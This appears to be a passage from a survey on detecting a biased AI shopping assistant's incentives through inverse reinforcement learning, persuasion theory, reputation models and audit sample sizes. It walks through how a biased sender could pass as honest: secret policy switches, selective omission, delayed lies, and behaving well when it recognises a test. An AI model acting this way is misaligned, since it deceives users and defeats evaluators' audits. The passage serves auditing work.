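The optimal model leaves by far the most uncertainty about the sender's incentives. As in the commission example, a sender that never errs reveals only its best option. An assistant that follows the logit formula and recommends B in 70% of its replies, A in 20% and not buying in 10% also reveals how the other two options compare. Skalse and Abate prove that under the two noisy models, a sender's behavior always determines how its payoff ranks every possible policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Under the optimal model,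 this is true only in marginal cases.

Even in the noisy models, two kinds of change to the reward leave the messages the same. The first moves reward between steps, as with the points for interest. The second moves reward between the possible results of a single message while keeping the average the same. Suppose a sales pitch for B leads to a sale 40% of the time and a plain description does so 20% of the time. If the agent gets a reward of 1 per sale, the pitch is worth 0.4 on average and the description 0.2. The agent would send the same messages if it instead got 0.4 for every pitch and 0.2 for every description, whatever the shopper then did.

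The difference matters once shoppers change. If they learn to distrust the pitch and it now sells B only 10% of the time, an agent rewarded per sale does better with the plain description, by 0.2 to 0.1. An agent rewarded for the messages themselves still does better with the pitch. Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. Under any of the three models, whatever behaviour the evaluator has observed, some of the payoffs that fit it will disagree about a new environment as much as two payoffs can, even if that environment responds only slightly differently from the old one.

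#### When the model is slightly wrong

No behavioural model is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors each model can tolerate. The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best action identifiable | Errors that still leave the full ranking of policies identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann (logit) | Any, if the sender uses every action sometimes and its best actions most | A wrong λ only |
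| Bonus for unpredictability | Some, but hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The middle column supports the logit model. Buchanan and Foster found that language models often depart from the logit formula, but an evaluator who uses it can still learn which message an assistant values most, provided that the assistant sends that message most often. The evaluator can be less sure of anything else, such as which message comes second. For example, an assistant that splits its replies 70, 20 and 10 may, simply out of habit, recommend A more often than it advises against buying.

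Mistakes about the environment are more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator believes that a certain message leads to a sale exactly half the time. A payoff that adds 1,000 after a sale and subtracts 1,000 after no sale then appears to add nothing on average, so the evaluator cannot rule it out from the data. If the true chance is 51%, the extra part is worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 per message, far more than a commission worth 1. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three models, even a tiny error about how the environment responds or in the discount factor can produce a large error in the inferred payoff. These are worst cases, and they matter much less if the evaluator has good reason to exclude payoffs as extreme as 1,000.

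Larger errors about discounting can mislead an evaluator even when no payoffs are extreme. Suppose a shop trains its assistant to maximise commissions over a customer's lifetime. Selling B to a shopper suited to A earns 1 now but loses the customer. Honest advice earns nothing now but leads to a return visit worth 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest advice is worth 1.35, so the assistant gives it. An evaluator who ignored return visits would conclude that the assistant values a suitable purchase at least as much as a commission, when it actually gives suitability no weight.

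Small errors in the observed frequencies can also reverse the inferred incentive under any model in which similar payoffs produce similar behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this concerns payoffs close to zero. For example, an assistant that mentions a weak battery in 51% of conversations slightly favours mentioning it, while one that mentions it in 49% slightly favours leaving it out. A thousand conversations would not reliably tell the two apart, but both have only a weak incentive.

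### When the ambiguity does no harm

Some differences between payoffs never affect a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment has a feature that changes independently of everything the agent does, observers cannot identify the payoff, however many agents they observe. The season is such a feature for a shopping assistant. Its payoff might include a bonus of 5 throughout December, but the assistant would receive that bonus whatever it recommended. Observers therefore could not detect the bonus, and would not need to know about it to predict the assistant's recommendations.

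Skalse and Abate generalize this idea. The ambiguity is harmless for a given question if all the payoffs that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same answer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar aim for games in which one fixed pair of policies is not enough to determine the payoff. The goal is to find a payoff that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour, even if the exact numbers are wrong.

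When the payoffs consistent with the data give different answers to a question, the evaluator can still calculate how much the difference matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the common practice of picking an arbitrary payoff from this feasible set and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across the set. That error measures how uninformative the data is for the question.

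The earlier estimates of *c*, the value of a sale of B relative to a suitable purchase, show how much depends on the question. An assistant that never steers A-suited shoppers to B has a *c* somewhere between 0 and 1 if it always maximises its payoff. One that steers half of them has a *c* between 0.9 and 1.1 if it may fall short of the maximum by 0.05. Assume that *c* is proportional to the commission:

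| Question | Never steers | Steers half |
|---|---|---|
| Would it steer A-suited shoppers if the commission halved? | No | Rarely, at most 11% of them |
| Would it steer them if the commission doubled? | Yes if *c* is above 0.5, no if below | Yes, at least 94% of them |
| What is *c*? | 0.5, give or take 0.5 | 1.0, give or take 0.1 |

An evaluator who arbitrarily chose *c* = 0 for the first assistant would call it honest and predict that no commission could sway it. The data supports neither claim, although it does support the prediction that a smaller commission would not change the assistant's messages.

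The reports that average 0.62 for products with a true average of 0.50 could come from a biased assistant or a mistaken one. Either way, a shopper who trusts the assistant will overrate the products by 0.12 on average, so a consumer group can warn the public without knowing which explanation is right. A regulator considering a ban on the commission needs to know, because the ban would bring a biased assistant's average down to 0.50 but leave a mistaken one's at 0.62.

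## Can a biased sender deliberately pass as an honest one?

A biased sender may imitate an honest one to keep its receivers' trust or to get past an evaluator. How well this works depends on what others can check. Outsiders can often see a sender's message distribution but not its disclosure policy, as when a university publishes how many students got each grade. Lin and Liu (2022) ask in *Credible Persuasion* what a sender can change without altering its message distribution.

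### Cheating within a fixed message distribution

The main example is a used-car seller who gives every car a pass or a fail. The price is fixed, and everyone knows that 30% of the cars are good. Buyers want a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller gets a payoff of 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one.

The seller promises to pass all the good cars and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Like the prosecutor's policy in Bayesian persuasion, which has the same numbers, this would be the best choice for a sender who had to keep the promise. But if buyers can see only that 60% of the cars pass, the seller can instead fail every good car and pass six-sevenths of the bad ones:

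| Per 100 cars | Promised policy | Secret switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good cars passed and sold | 30 | 0 |
| Bad cars passed and sold | 30 | 60 |
| Seller's payoff | 60 × 2 = 120 | 60 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 150 |

The seller could imitate a perfectly honest rival in the same way. An honest seller would pass only the 30 good cars, giving a pass rate of 30% and a payoff of 60. A dishonest one could match that pass rate by passing 30 bad cars and keeping all the good ones, for a payoff of 90.

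These schemes work only on buyers who take the ratings at face value. Lin and Liu call a policy *credible* if the sender, given how receivers respond, cannot gain by switching to another policy with the same message distribution. In the car example, no policy under which any cars are sold is credible. If buyers trusted some rating enough to buy, some good cars would have that rating and some bad cars would have a worse one, and the seller would gain by swapping their ratings. Buyers who understand this buy nothing, which leaves the seller with 30 good cars and a payoff of 30. That is 90 less than the seller would get if it could not cheat undetected.

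To test a policy, take two cases that occur under it, such as a good car that sells and a bad car that does not. The sender must not gain if the two exchange outcomes:

u(good, sold) + u(bad, unsold) ≥ u(good, unsold) + u(bad, sold)

Here u is the sender's payoff. Sometimes the sender can gain only by rotating three or more cases at once, so the full condition, called *cyclical monotonicity*, covers longer cycles too. Lin and Liu prove that a policy is credible if and only if it meets this condition. They contrast the car seller with a school that grades its students for employers and gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for placing nobody:

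| Sender | Payoff from the two cases | Payoff after the swap | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller who values keeping good cars | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |
| School that prefers to place strong students | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Seller who gets 1 per sale, whatever the quality | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |

The last seller neither gains nor loses by swapping, because its payoff depends only on how many cars sell, and the message distribution fixes that number. The definition of credibility counts an indifferent seller as credible, but if the seller even slightly preferred to keep good cars, its promise would no longer be credible.

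Suppose the headphone assistant earns the same commission on every sale of B and must keep its recommendations of B at the honest rate of 40%. It will sell B to 400 of 1,000 shoppers no matter which shoppers it chooses. To sell more, it would have to recommend B more often, and an evaluator who knew that B suits 40% of shoppers would notice.

The check fails if some shoppers earn the shop more than others. Suppose those better suited to A tend to add a warranty when they buy B, so that each earns the shop 2 instead of 1. The assistant could then double its commission from 400 to 800 by recommending B to 400 of them and to none of the shoppers B suits, and the rate in the logs would still be 40%.

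### Telling the truth to be believed later

A sender has a reason to be honest for a while if its receivers later learn whether its messages were true. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models advisers whose motives are uncertain. They become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that credibility to mislead.

A good record can be surprisingly weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a listener thinks that there is a 20% chance that an adviser is biased. An honest adviser would always tell the truth, and a biased one would tell it 95% of the time. After twenty true messages, the chance of bias is

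(0.2 × 0.95²⁰) / (0.2 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.8) = 0.072 / 0.872

or about 8%. If a biased adviser always tells the truth when little is at stake, and all twenty messages concerned small matters, the chance is still 20%. A single true message about something important could do far more. If a biased adviser would lie about it half the time, the chance of bias would fall to 11%, which would otherwise take 13 or 14 of the routine messages.

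In this example, one lie would expose the adviser. But a lying adviser can avoid exposure if honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus with imperfect information, and found that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

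Suppose every adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and in 5% of cases a biased adviser reports the opposite of what it believes. The honest adviser's messages are then right 90% of the time and the biased one's 86%. If the chance of bias starts at 20%, one wrong message raises it to only 26%, while a record of 18 right and 2 wrong messages puts it at 18%.

A biased sender may not be able to pass as honest forever. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when others observe a player's behaviour imperfectly, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. This is compatible with Benabou and Laroque's finding, since suspicion can keep rising without reaching certainty. But a thousand conversations may be too few for an evaluator to see this long-run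 effect. The theorem also does not rule out that a biased sender behaves well permanently because it would have to tell the truth even if everyone knew about its bias, for instance if shoppers would leave for good after one lie.

People seem to give up gains to stay credible. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up an experimental joint venture in which the leader knew more than the followers about the returns and often stood to gain more if everyone invested. Leaders managed their credibility by passing up some potentially profitable chances to recommend investing.

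### When honest advice looks biased

Honest advisers have reputations to protect as well, and *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that this can lead them to lie. Suppose an investor asks an adviser about an asset that is equally likely to do well or badly. The adviser's information is right three-quarters of the time. There is an 80% chance that she wants what is best for the investor, and a 20% chance that she is trying to offload the asset and always wants him to buy more. Afterwards, he sees how the asset did and returns for advice on another decision.

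If the second decision is as important to the biased adviser as the first, she always says "buy" in Morris's model. If the good adviser simply reports her information, the investor's estimate of the chance of bias changes from 20% as follows:

| Advice and result | New chance of bias |
|---|---|
| "Buy", and the asset does well | 25% |
| "Buy", and the asset does badly | 50% |
| "Don't buy", whatever the asset does | 0% |

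The investor trusts the adviser less after she says "buy", even when the advice turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would say it more often. An unbiased adviser with favourable information can expect the investor's estimate of the chance that she is biased to average 31% if she tells the truth and to fall to zero if she lies. She has no selfish reason to care about this, but she wants her advice to count next time, and she will lie now if the next decision matters enough.

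Once investors expect such lies, the lies stop helping her. The more often good advisers say "don't buy", the less the phrase reveals about the asset, and the more suspicious "buy" becomes. The biased adviser then gains less from saying "buy", since the investor would distrust her and ignore the advice. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough to good advisers, the first round of advice reveals nothing about the asset or the adviser.

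This makes an honest rate of 40% harder to use as a benchmark. In a shop that people suspect of pushing B, an assistant that cared only about its customers might recommend B to fewer than 40% of them, so that customers would listen when it mattered more. An evaluator who expected 40% might then infer a bias toward A. The assistant would not be strictly honest, since it would mislead some shoppers to help later ones. Morris notes that an adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one.

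The result also requires everyone to know which way a biased adviser would lean. If the biased adviser's interests were exactly opposed to the investor's, good advisers would have no particular message to avoid and could tell the truth without harming their reputations. Competition for trust can also leave experts honest. Horner and Onuchic, in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. They find an equilibrium in which the expert is honest even though the judge favours more extreme statements.

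If the adviser's information were perfect, a biased adviser could pass completely as a good one. In one of Morris's equilibria, the investor treats any false message as proof of bias, and both kinds of adviser tell the truth in the first round if they care enough about the second. The investor couldn't tell them apart by their first-round messages, even knowing the true state behind each one.

### Choosing which evidence to show

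In Gao (2022), *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, a sender with a large dataset can omit any observations but cannot invent them. Its best strategy is to omit observations so that the rest look like the data a better state would have produced.

One of Gao's examples concerns an algorithm that predicts rain. A good algorithm and a poor one differ in how often each result occurs. The owner of a poor algorithm with 1,500 test results can make them look exactly like a good algorithm's 1,000:

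| Result | Good algorithm, 1,000 tests | Poor algorithm, 1,500 tests | Results the owner drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts a dry day | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Correctly predicts rain | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Predicts rain on a dry day | 100 | 450 | 350 |
| Fails to predict rain | 100 | 150 | 50 |

The poor algorithm's owner drops 100 successes as well as 400 failures, because keeping those successes would make the proportions differ from a good algorithm's. The number of correct predictions of dry days limits how many results the owner can report. These predictions make up 60% of a good algorithm's results and 40% of a poor one's, so the poor algorithm needs 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much data to match a good one.

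A sender may also make too few errors of a certain kind to imitate another sender. In an extended version of the example, an algorithm of medium quality fails to predict rain in only 5% of tests, compared with 10% for the good one. With 1,500 tests, it would have 75 such failures, too few to match the good algorithm's 100. It would need 2,000 tests, more than the poor algorithm needs.

Gao points out that an observer cannot tell from published data alone whether senders are omitting observations, without some idea of how much data they should have. If receivers knew the exact amount, senders could not hide anything. When receivers don't know, they also doubt honest senders who have little data. In one version of the two-quality example, receivers start out 50% sure that the algorithm is good, and moderate amounts of data are the most common. A report larger than two-thirds of the maximum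 makes them certain, because a sender with a poor algorithm could not have supplied it. But a report smaller than a third of the maximum leaves them only 31% sure, even if it is complete and the algorithm is good.

We would learn less about a shopping assistant from the size of its report. Shoppers want a short answer, so the assistant could quote 20 reviews chosen from thousands without arousing suspicion.

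#### How many drawbacks to admit

A biased assistant that lists arguments for and against a product also has to decide how many drawbacks to admit. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) analyses an expert who can leave out arguments but cannot invent them, and a listener who doesn't know how many there are. An honest expert reveals them all. A biased expert reveals every argument for the product they favour, but also some against it, because an honest expert would rarely have nothing to say against a product.

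Suppose there are ten arguments for B and anywhere from none to ten against it, all equally likely. The persuader keeps the number of drawbacks it admits below a cutoff. For every report below the cutoff, the listener forms the same estimate of B's quality, which Dziuda measures as the share of all arguments that favour B. This estimate must equal the quality that a complete report exactly at the cutoff would show. Solving Dziuda's equation, which treats the number of arguments as continuous, gives these values:

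| Chance that the expert is a persuader | Most drawbacks a persuader admits | Listener's estimate of B's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 79% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 74% |

The more the listener trusts experts, the more drawbacks a persuader can leave out. Below the cutoff, the listener ignores how many drawbacks the expert lists, because a shorter list would mean a better product if the expert were honest but more hidden drawbacks if not, and the two effects cancel out.

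A persuader that admits two drawbacks can pass as honest in a single conversation, but would find this harder over many conversations. With a 20% chance of persuasion, an honest expert's list would exceed 2.6 drawbacks 74% of the time, while a persuader's never would. An evaluator with a few dozen such reports could tell honest experts from persuaders, unless the persuader expected the comparison and admitted more drawbacks.

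A listener who doesn't know which product the expert might be promoting is worse off. Dziuda finds that such a listener ignores short reports completely, since the expert could be hiding arguments on either side. Long reports are still useful. Someone promoting A would not volunteer many arguments for B, so a report with many of them must come from an honest expert or a persuader for B. Either would have revealed all the arguments for B, so the listener can rely on the number reported.

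### Patience and foresight

A biased sender will build a reputation for honesty only if it cares enough about the future. Suppose a lie today would earn it 1 and end its credibility, while a lie ten conversations later would earn 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later lie is worth 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 7.0 today, so the sender stays honest and waits. With a factor of 0.7, the later lie is worth only 0.56, so the sender lies at once. The choice changes at a factor of about 0.74. An evaluator is therefore more likely to catch impatient senders early, and a clean early record may mean only that the sender is patient.

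Patience does not necessarily help the good adviser. Morris extended the advice game to an endless series of decisions and found cases in which the adviser's messages could convey no information, even though the good adviser was extremely patient and the biased one extremely impatient. A patient adviser who told the truth would eventually earn a good reputation, but she would also lose little by lying to earn it sooner.

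A dialogue agent that treats every conversation separately, and whose training rewarded single replies, has no obvious reason to build trust, but its owner might. An assistant trained to maximise lifetime commissions, like the one in the earlier example, could learn to be honest about cables and biased about expensive headphones without forming a plan itself. Language models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an audit does not always predict their behaviour elsewhere.

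The other kinds of imitation require knowledge but no patience. The car seller can produce a 60% pass rate on average, without keeping count, by failing every good car and passing each bad one with probability 6/7. To choose that probability, though, the seller must know that 30% of the cars are good. The owner of the poor algorithm must know what a good algorithm's results look like, and Dziuda's persuader must know how suspicious its listeners are. A persuader that believed the chance of bias to be 20% when listeners put it at 50% would admit too few drawbacks in some conversations, but this wouldn't hurt it, because listeners would form the same estimate from any list below their own cutoff.

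## What further observations tell incentives apart, and how many are needed?

Two incentives that produce the same messages in one setting often produce different messages in another. An evaluator may therefore learn more from a few hundred conversations in a new setting than from a million more in the old one.

### Varying the receiver's options

Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, works out what an observer could learn from ideal data about a sender that follows Bayesian persuasion. The observer sees what receivers choose from many different menus, where some options are gambles, but never sees the sender's messages. The sender adapts its policy to each menu. The test in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* checks whether any persuading sender fits the choices. Jakobsen assumes that one does and proves that choices from enough menus determine its payoff, except for the scale and the zero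 point.

The proof depends on finding which outcomes the sender and receiver rank in the same order. Suppose the shop lets the shopper choose between two closed boxes. One contains headphones that do not suit the shopper, and the other contains a ticket with some chance of winning a suitable pair. Only the assistant knows which box is which. A suitable pair is worth 1 to both of them, and an outcome where the shopper gets nothing is worth 0 to both. The unsuitable pair is worth 0.2 to the shopper and 0.6 to the assistant because of the commission.

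| Ticket's chance of winning | Shopper prefers | Assistant prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Headphones | Headphones | The assistant tells, and the shopper always takes the headphones |
| 50% | Ticket | Headphones | The assistant says nothing, and the shopper gets the ticket half the time |
| 70% | Ticket | Ticket | The assistant tells, and the shopper always takes the ticket |

Once the ticket's chance of winning passes 60%, shoppers get it every time instead of half the time. The observer can conclude from this, without reading any messages, that the unsuitable sale is worth 0.6 to the assistant.

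Jakobsen considers four kinds of data. All four identify both parties' payoffs, but they differ in whether they also identify the prior, which is how common each party thinks each state is:

| What the observer knows | Does it identify the prior? |
|---|---|
| How receivers rank the menus before hearing anything | Yes |
| How often receivers choose each option overall | Yes |
| How often they choose each option in each state | Only if the two parties' interests differ |
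| Which options they ever choose | Only if the two parties' interests differ |

When the sender and receivers have the same interests, the sender reveals everything and receivers do what is best in each state. Shoppers suited to A buy A and shoppers suited to B buy B, whether B suits 40% of them or 70%. Choices recorded state by state therefore look the same in both cases, though overall sales would differ.

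These results require choices from every possible menu, a sender that optimises exactly, and receivers who know its policy. An auditor might have a handful of menus and a few hundred noisy choices from each. With just the 50% and 70% tickets, even a perfectly consistent assistant's choices would show only that the unsuitable sale is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to it.

Receivers' response to outside information also helps to separate incentives. Suppose a consumer group publishes independent test results. In Jakobsen's model, shoppers gain nothing from the results if the assistant fully shares their interests, because it would have told them everything already. If its interests are exactly opposed to theirs, the results can help them but can't hurt them. Publication can make shoppers worse off only if the assistant partly shares their interests, because it may respond by telling them less. If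 shoppers made worse choices after the results came out, that would therefore be evidence of partly shared interests.

An evaluator may also be able to observe how the sender ranks disclosure policies, a case that *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2021) analyses. The evaluator could collect such rankings from a language model by asking it to choose between policies, but the model's stated preferences might not match what it does with shoppers.

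### Varying the environment

In inverse reinforcement learning, the evaluator can change how people react to the messages. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first count how many unknowns remain after observing a single environment when the agent's choices follow the logit formula. Suppose a conversation has 10 possible stages with 5 possible messages at each, so there are 50 unknown rewards. The message frequencies at each stage must add up to 100%, so each stage provides only four independent numbers, or 40 in total. The ten missing numbers correspond to how valuable it is for the agent to be at each stage, and more conversations in the same environment will not supply them. Whatever values the evaluator assumes for them, some reward will fit the data.

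Observing the same reward in a second environment can close this gap. The second environment may differ in how people respond, or in how much the agent discounts the future. Cao and colleagues prove that the two environments together identify the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough. Specifically, any shift of reward between earlier and later stages that leaves behaviour unchanged in the first environment must change behaviour in the second, unless the shift only adds the same amount everywhere. As before, the reward's scale is unknown unless the evaluator knows how noisy the agent's choices are.

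The earlier example of the sales pitch shows the idea in a single step. The pitch sold B to 40% of shoppers and a plain description sold it to 20%, until shoppers learned to distrust the pitch and it sold B to only 10%. Let *g* be the assistant's reward for a sale and *h* its reward for using the pitch, whether or not the shopper buys. If it uses the pitch in 80% of conversations at first and 60% later, the log-odds give two equations:

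- Before: 1.39 = λ*h* + 0.20λ*g*
- After: 0.41 = λ*h* − 0.10λ*g*

Subtracting gives λ*g* = 3.27, so λ*h* = 0.73. A sale is therefore worth about 4.5 times as much to the assistant as the pitch. We could not have determined this ratio from observations in only one of the environments.

The assistant trained to maximise lifetime commissions gave honest advice because satisfied customers came back. To test for this incentive, an evaluator could have it advise people it knows will never return, such as tourists on their last day. An assistant optimising for suitability would still be honest, while one optimising only for commissions would sell them B.

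#### Environments that are too similar

With finite data, meeting the condition does not guarantee a precise estimate. Suppose that in the second environment the pitch sold B to 39% of shoppers instead of 10%. The equations would still have a unique solution, but the evaluator would divide the difference in log-odds by 0.01 instead of 0.30. With 1,000 conversations in each environment, the 95% margin of error for λ*g* would grow from about 0.7 to about 22. Reducing it to 0.7 again would take roughly a thousand times as many conversations.

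Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example. The agent's actions have no effect on what happens next in one environment and very little effect in the other. The pair satisfies the condition, yet a reward with the opposite sign from the true one fits the agent's behavior exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second. An agent that followed this reward would perform very badly in a third environment where its actions mattered. They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each.

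For an audit of a shopping assistant, this means choosing shoppers who react to what it tells them. If they buy the same thing whatever it recommends, auditors can learn little from its messages about which purchases it is trying to bring about.

### Choosing the next test

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that faces a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, and the demonstrator also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks. For example, a driver might have a known reward for parking in a space and an unknown reward for being considerate to other road users.

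If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the value of an unsuitable sale to the assistant lies between −1 and 1, where making no sale is worth 0, and the evaluator can attach a penalty to such sales:

1. With no penalty, the assistant makes the sale, so the value is between 0 and 1.
2. With a penalty of 0.5, it still makes the sale, so the value is between 0.5 and 1.
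3. With a penalty of 0.75, it declines, so the value is between 0.5 and 0.75.

After ten such tests, the range would be 0.002 wide. A single series of tasks can measure the rewards of many states, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states. But the method works only if the assistant always makes the best choice and the evaluator knows how much weight the assistant gives the penalty. If the evaluator writes "unsuitable sales lose 0.5 points" in a system prompt, the assistant may give those points more or less weight than intended.

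An evaluator who can only watch live conversations cannot choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues show that the learner may then never identify the reward, for instance if the same task keeps recurring, but it can still learn to predict behaviour. With *d* unknown components in the reward, their algorithm makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) mistakes, where a mistake is a choice that falls short of the best one by more than ε. The number of mistakes is limited because each one reveals something about the reward.

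Even when an evaluator can choose only from a fixed set of environments, choosing well can greatly reduce the data needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first try each environment in turn to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly choose the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes learned from 100. Choosing among environments did not help when they all revealed the same information. The evaluator also cannot learn any part of the reward that none of the environments reveals, however much data they collect.

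The most informative mazes were often ones in which the agent could not reach any of its goals. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other places. For a shopping assistant, the equivalent would be a conversation in which it cannot earn a commission, so anything it still leaves out must have another cause.

### A third condition for the commission example

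In the earlier commission example, two conditions gave a value of 1.61 for *k*/*w*, the weight on the commission relative to the harm. Suppose that the assistant also omits things for brevity. Let *s* be the payoff it gains from a shorter reply. The log-odds of withholding are then

ln[P(withhold) / P(mention)] = λ(*k* × commission − *w* × harm + *s*)

There are now three unknowns, so two conditions are not enough. The third condition has no commission and a harmless fact, which the assistant omits in 60 of 100 conversations:

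| Commission | Fact | Omitted, out of 100 | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Harmful | 20 | −1.39 | λ*s* − λ*w* |
| Yes | Harmful | 70 | 0.85 | λ*k* + λ*s* − λ*w* |
| No | Harmless | 60 | 0.41 | λ*s* |

The last row gives a brevity term of 0.41. The first row therefore gives λ*w* = 0.41 + 1.39 = 1.79 (after rounding), up from 1.39 before. The difference between the first two rows still gives λ*k* = 2.23, so *k*/*w* falls to about 1.25. The assistant cares more about harm than it seemed to, because part of that concern was offsetting its preference for short replies. A commission 80% as large as the current one would exactly offset the harm, compared with the earlier estimate of 62%.

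With 100 conversations in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the new ratio runs from about 0.9 to 1.7, so the evaluator cannot be sure that the commission outweighs the harm. Only the last two rows bear on this question, because if the commission and the harm cancelled out, the assistant would omit a harmful fact when there is a commission exactly as often as it omits a harmless fact when there is none. If the rates stayed at 70% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 180 conversations in each condition to rule this out.

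Fitting the model to three conditions does not test it, just as fitting it to two did not. A fourth condition could test it by combining the commission with a harmless fact that puts shoppers off as much as the harmful one does. The model predicts that the assistant would omit this fact in 93 of 100 conversations. If the assistant omitted it in only 75, the effects of the commission and the harm would not simply add up the way they do in the formula.

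The example suggests that an audit should vary the commission while keeping the product, the drawback and the shopper the same, and that the evaluator must know the true states. Experiments on language models can meet these requirements because the researchers write both the instructions and the product descriptions.

### How many conversations?

Suppose an honest assistant would recommend the sponsored product in 20% of conversations, and the evaluator wants to detect one that does so in 27%. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest assistant and wants an 80% chance of catching the biased one. A standard approximation for the number of conversations is

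*n* = [1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.27 × 0.73)]² / (0.27 − 0.20)² ≈ 217

or about 220. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. The evaluator would flag an assistant that recommended the sponsored product about 54 times or more, where an honest one would average 44.

The number depends heavily on the size of the bias, and on whether the evaluator knows the honest rate or has to measure it with a comparison group:

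| Biased assistant's rate | Conversations if the honest rate is known to be 20% | Conversations in each of two groups if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 | 64 |
| 27% | 220 | 450 |
| 22% | 2,500 | 5,100 |

These figures assume independent conversations. Asking the same 22 questions ten times each also produces 220 conversations, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, each group of ten carries as much information as 2.7 independent conversations, and the whole set as much as about 60. New questions are therefore more useful than repeated ones.

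Counting recommendations would also miss an assistant that makes recommendations at the same overall rate as an honest one but steers the most profitable shoppers. The evaluator has to learn more of the disclosure policy to detect this, and that can take far more data.

#### Learning a whole disclosure policy

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* analyses receivers who do not know the sender's policy and must learn it from experience. After each message, the receiver acts on the states that followed the same message in the past, then finds out the true state. The paper constructs a family of games with *n* equally likely states and asks how many rounds must pass before the sender does nearly as well as it would if the receiver knew the policy. To come within ε of that payoff, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to

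*n* / [ε²(ε + 1/*n*)]

If the permitted shortfall is ε = 1/*n*, the bound is proportional to *n*⁴, so doubling the number of states, which also halves the shortfall, multiplies the bound by 16. The paper shows that about *n*³ log *n* rounds are enough in a comparable game where the first mover has no private information.

This is difficult partly because a policy with more messages uses each one less often, so the receiver takes longer to learn what each means. It is also difficult because the best persuasive policies leave receivers only just persuaded, like the judge who convicted at exactly a 50% chance of guilt. A judge who had to learn the policy from 20 earlier incriminated defendants would have about a 41% chance of finding that fewer than 10 were guilty, and would acquit if that happened. If the true chance of guilt were 60%, the chance of this would be only about 13%.

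A sender whose audience learns from experience has a reason to use fewer, clearer messages. In one of the paper's simulations, a city planner warns visitors about incidents. The policy designed for visitors who know it in advance uses four messages, while the one designed for visitors who learn from experience uses two. A small set of clear messages does not prove that a sender is honest, since a biased sender may use them so that people learn to respond.

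The bound applies to specially constructed games and to the sender's payoff, so it does not give how many conversations an audit needs. But an evaluator who wants to reconstruct a whole policy has to estimate the same quantities as the receiver. With ten states and ten messages, that means 90 independent probabilities. A narrower question is usually a better place to start, such as how often the assistant recommends B to people whom A suits.

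### Where the honest baseline comes from

The figure of 220 conversations relies on knowing that an honest assistant would recommend the sponsored product 20% of the time. Researchers can guarantee this by choosing the sponsored products at random. In a study of people choosing an e-book, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Without knowing which book suited whom, they could therefore expect people to choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if sponsorship had no effect.

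In one group, a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of the 403 people chose a sponsored one, clearly above 20%. In another group, which used an ordinary search engine with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% did. The difference of 4.4 percentage points was not distinguishable from chance. Salvi and colleagues had planned for about 400 people per group to detect differences of around 10 points. By the formula for the table above, detecting a difference of 4.4 points would take about 1,200 per group. These rates describe what people chose, which can differ from what a chatbot recommends.

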